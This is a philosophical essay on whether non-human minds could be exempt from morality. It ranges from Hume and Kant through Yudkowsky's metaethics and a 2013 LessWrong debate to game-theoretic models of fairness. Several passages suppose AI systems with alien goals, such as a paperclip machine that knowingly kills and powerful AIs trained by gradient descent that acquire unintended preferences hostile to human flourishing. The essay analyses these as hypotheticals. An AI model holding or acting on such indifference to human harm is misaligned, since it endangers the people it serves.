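# Can a mind escape morality, and does caring about morality mean being human?

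## What would it mean for a mind to escape morality?

Some moral philosophers hold that morality binds every being that can reason. Others hold that it grows out of human nature, so a very different mind, such as one without a body or companions, might not be bound by it. That possibility has troubled even people who agree that morality grows out of human nature. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote about it on 16 March 1740 to Francis Hutcheson, the professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow.

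Before publishing the third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, on morals, Hume asked Francis Hutcheson whether it would be prudent to tone down a passage. He had written that when people call an action vicious, they mean only that their own nature makes them feel blame when they contemplate it. He had also compared virtue and vice to sounds, colours, heat and cold, which the science of the time placed in the mind and not in objects. Both men thought that feeling, or "sentiment", determines what is right and wrong, and Hume wished he could avoid concluding from this that morality "regards only human nature and human life". He argued that reason is the same in all rational beings, so a morality that came from reason would be the same for all of them. But only experience can show that two kinds of being feel alike, and humans have no experience of "superior beings". In Hume's view, those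 beings had given humans moral feelings to guide their conduct, much as they had given them bodily sensations, which they did not have themselves.

Critics had often pressed this point against Hutcheson. Hume advised him to discuss it in print if he thought the popular side was right, and otherwise to leave it alone out of common prudence.

Hume's premises do not prove the conclusion he dreaded, that no other kind of mind shares our morality. If morality rests on feeling, it follows only that nobody can know in advance whether another kind of mind shares it. A visitor from elsewhere with the right feelings would fall within morality on Hume's own terms.

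Immanuel Kant took the opposite view in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that the command not to lie applies to every rational being, not just to humans. He thought its basis lies in concepts of pure reason and can't be found by studying human nature or human circumstances.

### Who judges, and who is owed concern

Hume's phrase about human nature and human life could refer to the beings who make moral judgments and are held to them, or to the beings whose treatment the judgments are about. David McNaughton (1991), in *The Importance of Being Human*, starts from Hume's letter and separates the two readings. McNaughton was replying to a paper of the same title by the philosopher Cora Diamond, and both papers appear in *Human Beings* (1991), a Royal Institute of Philosophy collection edited by David Cockburn.

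McNaughton borrows from Diamond a sentence with two blanks that can be filled independently. It can be paraphrased as "we xs judge conduct and character together, in so far as they affect ourselves and our fellow ys." If x is "humans" and y is "creatures that can feel", humans do all the judging, but they take every feeling creature into account. If x is "rational beings" and y is "humans", a reasoning Martian could join the discussion, but the discussion would give no weight to harm done to other Martians.

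McNaughton thinks the context makes clear that Hume was asking about x. The letter bears this out, since Hume wonders whether superior beings have moral sentiments at all and never asks whether anybody owes them kindness. McNaughton also reads Hume's later work on morals as including animals, to some extent, among the objects of concern. So someone can believe that only humans can take up the moral point of view without believing that only humans matter.

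A moral agent is a being to whom moral requirements apply and who can be guided by them. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. In *Agents versus recipients*, Vinit Haksar (1998) gives animals as the standard example of patients, which he calls "recipients", who are not agents. Utilitarians agree that animals are patients, because they think any being with feelings is owed consideration to the extent that it has them. Philosophers who think that only persons are ends in themselves disagree, and condemn cruelty to animals because it may indirectly harm persons.

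The reverse case, an agent who is not a patient, is stranger. Haksar thinks no such agent could exist, unless "agent" has a weak sense that includes robots and corporations, which feel nothing. The minds imagined in this debate are often of this kind, in that they reason but it is unclear whether anything could hurt them.

Whether a mind can escape morality is a question about agents. Everybody around a newborn baby has duties to it, even though it has none itself. Similarly, a mind that escaped every moral requirement might still be owed protection.

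### Where morality might come from

What philosophers expect of a non-human mind depends a good deal on what they think moral claims are.

Moral realists think that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005). Their opponents are either non-cognitivists, who think moral claims do not purport to report facts, or error theorists, who think they do but that none is true. Moral sentimentalists think emotions and desires play the leading role in morality, whether they make up moral thought, help make moral claims true or are the source of moral knowledge, according to the same encyclopedia's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014). Moral relativists think that a moral judgment is true or justified only relative to the moral standard of some person or group.

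Antti Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, still defines sentimentalism, the tradition of Hume and Hutcheson, partly by its lack of a moral law binding on all rational creatures. The philosopher Gilbert Harman, in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, explains relativism by comparing wrongness to motion. A thing moves only relative to some background, and Harman thinks an act is wrong only relative to a framework, a set of demands that the agent has strong reasons to follow.

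In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 62% of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26% anti-realism. These realists need not think that morality binds every possible mind, only that some moral claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that only some versions of realism also hold that moral facts are independent of human thought and practice. A realist could hold that moral facts are about what humans need to live together and have no bearing on a creature with other needs. Conversely, a sentimentalist could find that the relevant feelings are widespread, so that morality applies to many kinds of mind.

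### Four kinds of escape

People who talk of a mind escaping morality, or standing outside it, can mean at least four things.

- Moral requirements do not apply to the mind. Some people would say this of invulnerable Martians who land on Earth and care nothing for humans: whatever they do to us, they do no wrong.
- Moral requirements apply, but the mind never has occasion to use them. A castaway with no hope of rescue is still forbidden to steal, and there is nobody to steal from.
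- The mind recognises moral requirements and is not moved by them. A swindler agrees that it is wrong to empty a pensioner's savings account, means it, and feels no reluctance whatever about doing it.
- The mind cannot grasp moral requirements. A cat plays with a wounded bird and has no notion that there could be anything wrong in this.

Harman uses a story about Martians in class to find out which of his students are relativists. He tells them that the Martians do not care about human beings in any way and have no reason whatsoever to refrain from harming them, then asks whether it would be wrong for the Martians to do so. Harman counts the students who say no as relativists. Others say it would be wrong, and add that the Martians have a moral reason not to harm people. When Harman reminds them that the Martians in the story have no reason at all, some withdraw the claim that the harm would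 be wrong. The rest reply that they thought he meant no reason of self-interest, and that they cannot see how the Martians could lack a moral reason. Harman thinks only this last group are clearly not relativists.

The test is not conclusive, because Harman builds into the story that the Martians have no reason to refrain, which a Kantian would deny. He also assumes that a moral demand applies only to those with strong reasons to follow it, which is why the wavering student has to retreat. Someone could reject that assumption and say that the Martians do wrong even though they have no reason not to. The exchange does show clearly where people disagree. One side thinks that a being's reasons depend on what it cares about, so a completely indifferent being is exempt. The other side thinks that some requirements are categorical, meaning that they apply to an agent whatever it wants, and so considers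 the Martians wicked rather than exempt.

So people disagree about whether a mind unmoved by morality is exempt from it. They disagree much less about a mind that cannot grasp morality. Hardly anyone blames the cat, and the usual definition of a moral agent excludes it by requiring that the being can be guided by moral requirements. The castaway lacks only the occasion for morality. If a ship arrives tomorrow, it would be wrong for him to rob the crew, and nobody will need a new argument to show that the rule applies to him. A mind in his position would have escaped morality in the weakest of the four ways.

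Philosophers disagree about whether the swindler is possible as described. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. On their view, a man who feels no such motivation has not made the judgment and is only repeating what he knows other people call wrong. Externalists think a person can sincerely make the judgment and feel no motivation to act on it. In PhilPeople's survey, 41% of philosophers favored internalism and 39% favored externalism. If the internalists are right, there are fewer kinds of escape than the list suggests, because a mind that seems to understand morality and ignore it either doesn't understand it or feels some motivation that it doesn't show.

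### Three meanings of "human"

"Human" is as ambiguous as "escape". It can mean a member of the species. It can also mean a being with human-like values, which cares about roughly the things humans care about, for their own sake, whatever its history. Or it can mean a being with a human-like origin, whose values came from human evolution, human upbringing or training on what humans have produced.

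A mind can belong to the human species, have human-like values or have a human-like origin, and it can have some of these without the others. A man without a conscience is human but may share few human values. Creatures on a distant planet might have evolved to look after their young, keep promises and resent cheats, which would give them human-like values without human ancestors. A computer program that learned everything it knows from human writing has a human-like origin, but that doesn't settle what it values.

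The claim that only a human could care about morality can mean three things, depending on whether "human" refers to a species, a set of values, or an origin. If it refers to the species, the claim is bold, and a single conscientious alien would refute it. If it refers to values, the same alien is not a counterexample, because a being that cares about what humans care about counts as human in that sense. That makes the claim safer, but it may also make it true by definition. If it refers to origins, the claim is a historical one, that minds come to care about morality only through humans.

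### The exchange of 2013

The question took its present form in autumn 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. ChrisHallquist (2013), in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, asked what readers had found so hard about a series of essays on the nature of morality by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. The post drew more than two hundred comments.

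The top-rated answer, by a commenter called Ishaan, treated the problem as mostly verbal. On Ishaan's reading, Yudkowsky uses "good" to mean something close to what humans would agree to value if they knew more and thought better. In that sense, an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips does not believe that paperclips are good. It can accept that killing is immoral and still kill, because it has no interest in being moral. Ishaan suggested that many readers instead use "good" for whatever code of conduct a given agent holds. In this second sense, Yudkowsky's "pebblesorters", invented creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of prime size, have a morality of their own, though in Yudkowsky's sense they are as far outside morality as the paperclip machine. Some apparent disagreements about whether alien minds escape morality are about what "good" means, so it is worth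 checking for that before looking for other explanations.

Further down the page, the commenter Vaniver doubted that human ideas of right were special in the way Yudkowsky seemed to imply. A commenter whose name no longer appears replied that this could not be judged from outside, because "You can't divorce yourself from being human while thinking about morality." Vaniver answered that, as far as he could tell, he could, and asked whether any test would settle it. The other commenter said that none would, and that the question was as silly as asking what it would be like to outrun light. Viliam_Bur then argued that a neutral disembodied mind, an imagined reasoner with no human attachments, would be a human in disguise if it took an interest in morality. TheAncientGeek granted that a disembodied mind that takes itself to be all there is would have little need to think about morality, but said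 that any mind living among others would need something like it. Carinthium objected that apes have a morality too, and that even a wholly amoral being could think about morality in order to predict what humans will do.

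## Does an interest in morality show that a mind is human?

Viliam_Bur's remark about a human in disguise draws on Yudkowsky's theory of what the word "right" means, which he published in a series of essays in the summer of 2008. Someone could accept the theory and still reject the remark, which is about how often other kinds of mind would take an interest in what is right.

### What "should" stands for

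Yudkowsky opens *The Meaning of Right* (2008) with a child tied to a railway track. If someone should save the child, and flipping a switch will stop the train, then they should flip the switch. If pressing a button pulls a string that moves the switch, they should press the button. When a result should happen, so should the actions that bring it about. Anyone who keeps asking why eventually reaches an answer like "so that the child lives". Most people value the child's life for its own sake, as a terminal value.

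A simple planning machine could work the same way. Suppose an engineer builds one to save children. It starts from the outcomes in which the child lives, labels every step that leads there, and carries out the labelled steps it can. For this machine, "should" stands only for "leads to the child living". Human brains label things too, but spelling out what the human "should" stands for would take an enormous sentence, covering questions such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, and whether they control their own lives. Nobody can write the whole sentence down, because people use it all day without being able to inspect it. It also includes the arguments that would change a person's mind if she heard them, so her present values only approximate the ones she would hold after hearing everything.

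Yudkowsky identifies rightness with this huge computation but denies that this makes it a matter of opinion. Suppose a mind sees at a glance what remainder a group of objects leaves when divided by five, so that seventeen apples look "two-ish" to it. The apples aren't labelled with the remainder, but it really is 2, and anyone who saw them as "three-ish" would be wrong. He thinks rightness is also a property that only a particular computation picks out, and that an act either has it or lacks it.

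In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the computation behind the word "right" stays the same when a person's desires change. He thinks that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, he might do it, but it would still be wrong, because "right" never meant "whatever I happen to want". He compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, an ordinary calculator works out two plus three. The other calculator works out what it is itself going to display, so any number it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks people reason about right and wrong like the ordinary calculator. If they reasoned like the other one, they would be delighted to be rewired to crave something plentiful, such as iron atoms.

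One reader objected that people do change their own desires. Ascetics train themselves to want less, and few people would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader replied that these people change only what they want as a means, not what they value for its own sake. That seems right about the pill, since someone who takes it already wanted to be healthy and to enjoy her drink, and the pill lets her do both.

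The philosopher Toby Ord had summarised the theory as "I should do X" meaning "I would try to do X if I were fully informed", and Yudkowsky had rejected the summary. Ord then raised a harder problem by asking where each person's fixed question comes from. If someone's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she mistaken either before or after it? He added that philosophers commonly call a position like Yudkowsky's relativism or anti-realism. The theory can answer Ord's question in clear cases. A slaveholder who hears an argument and frees his slaves has discovered what his own computation implied, whereas a man who swallows the murder pill has replaced his computation with a different one. Religious conversion and growing old fall somewhere between, and it is hard to see how the theory would classify them.

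### The Pebblesorters

*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is Yudkowsky's parable about the Pebblesorters, who cannot explain what makes a heap correct. They are sure that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. A leader called Biko once built a heap of 91, and his followers copied it for centuries before educated Pebblesorters turned against it. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19. The reader can see that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles, and that 91 (7 × 13) and 1957 (19 × 103) are not prime.

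Some Pebblesorters, the Heap Relativists, think that opinion about heaps changes without improving. They warn that an artificial intelligence might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. The other Pebblesorters find this absurd. They argue that smarter creatures have always built better heaps, so a superintelligence would surely see at once that 8 is wrong.

Yudkowsky thinks both parties are mistaken. The Relativists are wrong to think that anything goes, because Biko got it wrong by a standard that he and his critics shared. But a very clever mind that understood primes perfectly might have no wish to build prime heaps. Humans and Pebblesorters are also answering different questions, so they don't disagree about what is right. A human shown a heap of 8 will agree that 8 is not prime and will leave the heap alone. A Pebblesorter could agree that melting down a hospital's equipment to make pebbles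 would kill people, and do it anyway.

A reader commented under the story that of course there is no right way to sort pebbles, but that if there is an absolute morality and AIs are smart enough to find it, they will. The objection is fair, because the parable relies on its readers already believing that nothing in the universe favours prime heaps. Yudkowsky and the moral realists disagree about whether anything favours kindness, and the story assumes his answer, so it can only illustrate his side.

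### No argument moves every mind

Yudkowsky argues for part of his position in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). A trillion bits could describe as many as two to the trillionth power minds, so the claim that every mind accepts a particular argument has up to that many chances to be false. Minds are also physical systems. If one registers its agreement when a transistor puts out +3 volts, an engineer could build a near-copy in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy would hear the same argument and not accept it, so whether an argument compels anyone depends on the mind that hears it.

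Yudkowsky thinks people resist this because they picture a reasonable core inside every mind, which could review the mind's programming and overrule the bad parts. He says a mind stripped of all its assumptions would be a rock, not the impartial judge they imagine, an "ideal philosopher of perfect emptiness". Even learning from experience requires starting assumptions. Suppose two reasoners see someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Both apply the laws of probability correctly, but one gives the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red and the other gives it 2/7, because they began with different assumptions about the barrel. A reasoner with no assumptions could not estimate the chance.

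In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls hoping in 1999 that a superintelligence without any moral views would work out what was right. He later saw that it would have no way of telling whether it had succeeded. If it did not know what would count as evidence that something is right, the word "right" would mean no more to it than a nonsense word like "wakalixes". So even a neutral mind that asks what is right must already have something built in that lets it recognise an answer.

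That built-in part doesn't have to be a human value, or any value at all. A historian who knows what counted as heresy in medieval Toulouse can search the records for it without thinking that heresy is bad.

The lack of universally compelling arguments does not set morality apart, either. In the 2013 thread, ChrisHallquist pointed out that Yudkowsky meant his claim to cover mathematics and science as well. byrnema was astonished and said that of course those subjects have universally compelling arguments. hairyfigment replied that a computer programmed to print "2+2=5" will keep printing it whatever anyone tells it. Nobody concludes from such a computer that arithmetic is a human custom. TheAncientGeek thought this meant the argument did not threaten moral realism, since realists never supposed they could persuade the insane or the very stupid. They need only hold that suitably motivated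 and equipped people can discover moral truths, as they discover mathematical ones.

How many minds could recognize the realist's moral truths depends largely on what "suitably motivated" means. If it means wanting to know the truth, a great many might. If it means already caring about people, perhaps only minds that resemble ours could, and it is still unclear how common those are.

Morality also differs from physics, as another commenter illustrated with an example of two countries at war. If they are fighting over a disagreement about physics, the one closer to the truth tends to win, but if they are fighting over morality, everyone dies and little is learned. False beliefs about physics hamper a mind whatever its goals, while ignoring morality brings no such general disadvantage unless the mind's neighbours impose one. We therefore have a reason to expect alien minds to share our physics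 that does not automatically extend to our morals.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects "h-right"

Vaniver suggested in the same thread that Pebblesorters who studied humanity would notice a cluster of things that humans care about, label it "h-right", and call their own standard "p-right". Yudkowsky won't use "h-right" for what he means by "right", since the label suggests that saving the child is right because of something about humans. He thinks that humans are the ones who care about rightness, but that saving the child is right because the child lives.

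The commenter nshepperd used the pebbles to explain the distinction. A person told to sort pebbles into prime heaps will start by calculating some primes, while a person told to do whatever Pebblesorters care about will have to find a Pebblesorter and question it. The two instructions lead to the same heaps, but the definition of "prime" does not mention Pebblesorters.

In philosophy, a rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. "Eight" is a rigid designator, but "the number of planets" is not, because it would have picked out nine if the solar system had formed with an extra planet. nshepperd applied this idea to "good" by supposing that humans value cake. If "good" means "whatever humans value", then mud would have been good if humans had valued mud. If "good" is a rigid designator for cake, then cake would still have been good, and the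 humans who valued mud would not have cared about goodness.

Yudkowsky uses "right" as a rigid name, although the thing it names is far more complicated than cake. The commenter komponisto says Yudkowsky defends this usage in "No License To Be Human", another essay from August 2008. In it, he argues against the idea that changing human values tomorrow would change what people mean by "morality" today. Larks, who had studied academic philosophy, complained that Yudkowsky misused the term "rigid designation", but found the theory much clearer after realising that Yudkowsky was basically talking about rigid designation.

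Vaniver, still not satisfied, compared the Parthenon's 46 exterior columns with the sum 15 × 2 + 8 × 2, which also equals 46. The builders could have chosen a different number of columns, but the sum could not have come out differently. Vaniver thought that what humans care about is like the columns, and that Yudkowsky was treating it like the sum. Rigid designation lets Yudkowsky accept both halves of the comparison. Humans might have cared about other things, just as the Parthenon might have had 40 columns, but pulling a child off the track would still have saved her life.

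A Pebblesorter can do exactly the same with "correct", which is the theory's weak point. The commenter gjm said that to many people the theory sounds exactly like relativism with some terminological games added. A reader of *Could Anything Be Right?* similarly objected that a precept found in our DNA is no less arbitrary than one found on a stone tablet. The reader was answering Yudkowsky, who had asked what would make a tablet reading "Thou shalt murder" a morality if nothing in human beings could ever respond to it.

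In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky replies that asking why happiness is good is like asking why 4 = 4, because happiness is part of what "good" stands for. This will satisfy people who already care about happiness, but it gives nobody else a reason to start caring, and he never claimed that it would.

Under the theory, a creature with no connection to Earth could care about rightness if the definition of rightness does not mention humans. Viliam_Bur's argument addresses the separate question of whether there are many such creatures.

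### The human in disguise

Viliam_Bur wrote that if Vaniver were not human, he would care about paperclips or something else instead of morality. Otherwise, he argued, it would be very hard to explain how Vaniver's mind had found morality among all the things a mind could value. The steps below set out this argument, with an unstated assumption added as the third.

1. There are a vast number of things that a mind could value.
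2. Morality is a tiny target among them.
3. A mind whose values do not come from humans is no more likely to hit this target than any other target of the same size.
4. So such a mind will almost certainly take no interest in morality.
5. So a supposedly neutral mind that does take an interest is almost certainly a human in disguise.

This is an argument from probability, so it does not show that a non-human mind interested in morality is impossible. Suppose a stranger opens a lock with a twelve-digit code on his first attempt. The owner will conclude that somebody told him the code, though he could have guessed it, at odds of one in a trillion. But if she never changed the code from the factory setting of twelve zeros, a correct guess is not so unlikely, because people are more likely to try that code, even though the number of possible codes is the same.

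A calculation shows how much depends on that likelihood. Suppose that 1% of all minds are of human origin, and that every one of them is interested in morality. Let *q* be the probability that a mind of any other origin is interested. Then the chance that an interested mind is of human origin is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*q*).

It is easier to picture with 10,000 minds, of which 100 are of human origin and 9,900 are not.

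| Value of *q* | Interested minds of other origin | Chance that an interested mind is of human origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-100 | practically none | nearly 100% |
| 0.0001 | about 1 | about 99% |
| 0.01 | 99 | about 50% |
| 0.5 | 4,950 | about 2% |

The figure of 2^-100 would be correct if an interest in morality required a mind to turn out the right way on a hundred independent points, each with a 50% chance. Viliam_Bur's inference would then almost certainly be right, even if only one mind in a trillion had a human origin. With *q* at 0.01, the inference would be right only about half the time. With *q* at 0.5, it would be wrong for about 98 of every 100 minds interested in morality.

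The 1% is invented, and it also matters because the odds are about even when *q* roughly equals the share of minds that come from humans. But the argument depends on a claim about *q*, and its first two steps do not supply that number. They count possibilities, as one might count the codes on the lock, and only the third step turns the count into a probability.

### How minds come to care about things

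Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which replaces the Pebblesorters with birdlike aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. *Orthogonality*, a supplement on the book's website, defends the thesis that a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary separately. Its example is a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She will keep making them even if she finds cubes boring. The reasoning she uses to make cubes for money could directly drive the actions of another mind, which would make cubes for their own sake.

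So there could be a brilliant mind that cares only about cubes. The authors add that the thesis doesn't cover how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal, so we can't learn from it what *q* is.

One passage in the book seems to go further. Yudkowsky and Soares write that most alien species would not want their homes to contain a large prime number of stones, because there are so many other ways to be, and they compare this prediction to predicting that a lottery ticket won't win. Similarly, they say, most powerful AIs made by anything like present methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people. A reader who quoted the passage in *iabied misc discussion thread*, a LessWrong discussion of September 2025, called this a counting argument. A narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, but that doesn't show that people aiming at it will miss. Another participant called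 the mistake the "random potshot" fallacy. It treats making a mind as a shot fired at random into the space of possible minds, although nobody makes minds that way.

More counting cannot answer this objection, which undoes the third step of Viliam_Bur's argument as it stands.

The book is less open to this objection because it also includes a claim about how engineers make AI. Engineers train these systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a system's internal numbers little by little to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think the only preferences this method makes especially easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones. They may be wrong, but this is the right kind of evidence for estimating *q*.

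In a dialogue in *Orthogonality*, the more sceptical of two alien birds doubts that other species have a sense of humour, but guesses that love and friendship are less complicated and could evolve in quite a few of them. She is less optimistic about machines. If she is right, *q* has no single value, and an interest in morality is weaker evidence of human origin in a mind that evolved than in one that somebody built.

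The same point had come up in 2013, when TheAncientGeek asked Ishaan whether aliens could have love. Ishaan said they might, just as they might have legs, and that wolves have both while snakes have neither. TheAncientGeek asked why anyone would then define morality in a human-centred way. Yudkowsky can answer that he doesn't, because love is on his list and his definition doesn't mention humans. But the more items on the list evolution tends to produce, the less the whole list looks like the result of a hundred coin tosses. Wolves are only modest evidence of this tendency, because they are mammals like us and may have inherited their attachments from the same ancestors.

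*Against Coercion* (2026) describes two ways in which AI might come to share human moral values. If moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, AI might discover and adopt them, whatever its nature. Alternatively, AI might incorporate the values that evolved in humans into its own worldview. Only the discovery of moral truths would count against Viliam_Bur's argument. An AI that took its values from humans would have a human-like origin, as his argument predicts for moral minds. For the same reason, a chatbot that learned from human writing does not show that *q* is high, even if it discusses right and wrong fluently.

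### How large is the target?

The size of the target depends on what "morality" means. Vaniver thought its natural meaning was closer to "things other people should do". Any agent that deals with others has a stake in how they divide a windfall, so he wanted a notion of fairness that paperclip makers, Pebblesorters and humans would all find interesting. When nshepperd objected that "should" itself needed explaining, Vaniver replied that he was trying to label morality, not explain it. A label is enough for estimating *q*. If morality covers any rules for getting along, it is a large target for minds that deal with others.

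If morality means Yudkowsky's whole computation, far fewer minds would count as interested in it, and humans might not count either. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in ChrisHallquist's thread, thought the theory needed human values to converge as people learn more and remove contradictions from their views, but he could not find an argument that they would. ChrisHallquist pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky argues that humans share a common psychology. Muehlhauser called this a hand-wave and listed nine works that are pessimistic about convergence and one that is optimistic. Ishaan replied that some of the nine show only that rational agents need not converge, which leaves open whether humans do.

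Yudkowsky hopes for agreement only among "neurologically intact" humans. If three people find a pie, he expects all of them to think of dividing it equally. A third each is still fair if one of them is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, even though the others may never persuade him.

This is a problem for the claim that a mind that cares about morality is a human in disguise. If "morality" is narrow enough to exclude aliens who love their young and keep their promises but take a different view of revenge, it also excludes many humans, and being human no longer explains why a mind cares about morality. If it is broad enough to include an Aztec priest and a Quaker, it may include some of the aliens. Yudkowsky could reply that the priest and the Quaker are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. They may be, but that is another fact about how many kinds of mind are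 possible, and it does not tell us how often minds of other origins turn out to be similar to those two.

### Interest, values and origin

Viliam_Bur said that a neutral mind would hardly spend a few seconds thinking about morality. His reasons concern what minds value, but minds also think about many things they don't value for their own sake. The maker of titanium cubes in *Orthogonality* could do very well on a written ethics exam, and it would have good reason to learn ethics if humans controlled the titanium. Vaniver made the related point that a neutral mind attends to paperclips when it models a paperclip maker, so attending to morality when it models humans does not make it human.

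The argument is stronger if it is restricted to minds that value morality for its own sake. But a neutral mind has no values of its own, so the restricted argument doesn't apply to the mind that Viliam_Bur set out to unmask. A mind that does value morality for its own sake has human-like values to that extent, but he still needs *q* to be small to infer that it has a human-like origin.

A Pebblesorter who visited Earth would find people who have spent their whole careers on prime numbers. If she reasoned as he does, she would conclude that they must be Pebblesorters in disguise, because primes are a tiny part of the endless things a mind could care about. But some of them study primes only to encrypt bank transfers, and others really do love primes but came to do so without any help from her species.

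Viliam_Bur could fairly answer that unrelated minds are bound to discover primes because primes are simple, while human morality has a great many parts. His argument is strong if morality is complicated throughout. But if morality has a simple core that many kinds of mind would discover, caring about that core wouldn't show that a mind is human.

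## How much of morality would any social mind share?

TheAncientGeek and Vaniver both thought that any mind living among others would have a use for something like morality. TheAncientGeek argued that such minds compete for resources and need some way to share them out, and that social minds make up a large part of the space of possible minds. If so, an interest in morality is poor evidence that a mind is really human.

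In the remark about the space of minds, TheAncientGeek counts possibilities, as Viliam_Bur did, so we can't learn from it how many social minds actually come to exist. But TheAncientGeek also gives a mechanism, and we can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when it operates and what it produces.

### When honesty pays

Suppose two traders who share no language exchange goods by leaving sacks on a beach at night. Each can fill its sack with goods or with sand. If both leave goods, each gains 3. If both leave sand, each gains 1. If one leaves goods and the other leaves sand, the cheat gains 5 and the victim gains 0.

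Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the traders will meet only once, sand is the better choice whatever the other does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two traders who both see this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

Now suppose they expect to trade again, and each follows a simple rule: send goods until the other sends sand, and after that send only sand. Let *δ* be the weight a trader gives to the next exchange compared with the present one. It may be low because the trader is impatient, or because the next exchange may never take place. A trader who stays honest gets

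3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + … = 3 / (1 − *δ*).

A trader who cheats tonight gets 5 once and 1 on every later night:

5 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*), honesty does at least as well when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, which means

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Weight on the next exchange | Total from staying honest | Total from cheating tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
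| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The threat to end trade permanently is harsh, since one sack that splits open on the way would ruin both traders. A milder rule is to start honestly and then copy what the other trader did last time. This rule needs a somewhat higher weight, two-thirds, because a cheat could otherwise profit by alternating between sand and goods.

The calculation doesn't require the traders to be human or to like each other. A Pebblesorter could trade wire for pebbles with a machine that wants only paperclips, and both could trade honestly for centuries. But each must be able to recognise the other and remember what it did, because a trader who can come back under a new name has no reason to be honest. They must also be likely to meet again, and each must lose something if the trade stops.

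### One set of incentives, many rules

It is also stable for both traders to send sand every night. If one trader always cheats, the other only loses by being honest, so two minds can live side by side forever without ever starting to trust each other.

Lopsided rules can also last. Suppose the first trader sends goods every night and the second sends them only two nights out of three. The first averages 2 a night and the second about 3.7. The first trader may resent this, but it will get only 1 a night if it stops, so it will keep sending goods if it cares enough about the future. According to the folk theorem, a general result in game theory, nearly any pattern can last among sufficiently patient players as long as each does better under it than it could by itself once the others turned on it. We should therefore expect social minds to have some rules about returning favours, but we can't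 work out which rules just from the fact that they are social.

Property works in a similar way. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied contests in which the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the prize. Both sides gain from any rule that settles the matter without a fight, such as "whoever got there first keeps it" or "whoever comes second takes it." Either rule is stable once everybody follows it, though under the second, newcomers would keep displacing whoever was there before them.

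Vaniver's point about everyone's stake in dividing a windfall has the same problem, because that stake may be only a wish for the biggest share. Suppose two players each write down the share they want. Both get what they asked for if the demands fit within the sum, and otherwise neither gets anything. Equal demands are stable, because a player who asks for more gets nothing and a player who asks for less gets less. A split of one third and two thirds is stable for the same reason.

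In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used computer simulations to find out which split would evolve. His simulated players demanded a third, a half or two thirds, and demands that earned more than the average became more common in the next generation. When the starting mix of players was random, about 62% of the runs ended with everyone demanding half.

The other 38% got stuck with half the population demanding a third and half demanding two thirds. The modest players always got their third. The greedy ones got two thirds when they met a modest player and nothing when they met each other, so they also averaged a third. A newcomer who demanded half would succeed only against the modest players, average a quarter, and die out. Yet everyone would have received half if they had all demanded it.

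Equal shares did better when players tended to meet their own kind. In later work with Jason Alexander, Skyrms had players bargain with their neighbours and imitate the successful ones, and equal division took over almost every time. So Vaniver has some support, at least for players who are interchangeable. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young (2001) gave each simulated player a visible but meaningless mark. Some populations settled into a custom in which players with one mark regularly took more than players with the other. Different kinds of minds meeting for the first time could not avoid carrying such marks.

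### Creatures that cannot hit back

The traders keep their agreement because each can stop sending goods. If the first trader could take the second's sack every night, and the second could neither hide it nor stop filling it, the first would get 5 every night instead of 3. Caring more about the future would then make the robbery more attractive.

Hume described this problem two centuries before anyone formulated the prisoner's dilemma. *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, a section of his *Treatise*, begins with the observation that nature has given humans more wants than other animals and very limited means of meeting them. Hume also thought people are generous, but mostly to their relatives and friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he concluded that natural kindness could not account for justice, and that humans had worked together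 to create the rules of property and promising.

Philosophers now call the conditions under which such rules have a point the "circumstances of justice." Hume describes them in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Nobody would need property if everything people wanted were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. In a shipwreck or a famine, things are so scarce that the rules give way to self-preservation.

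Hume then imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and that they could have no rights or property. He believed this was plainly the situation of animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position toward American Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

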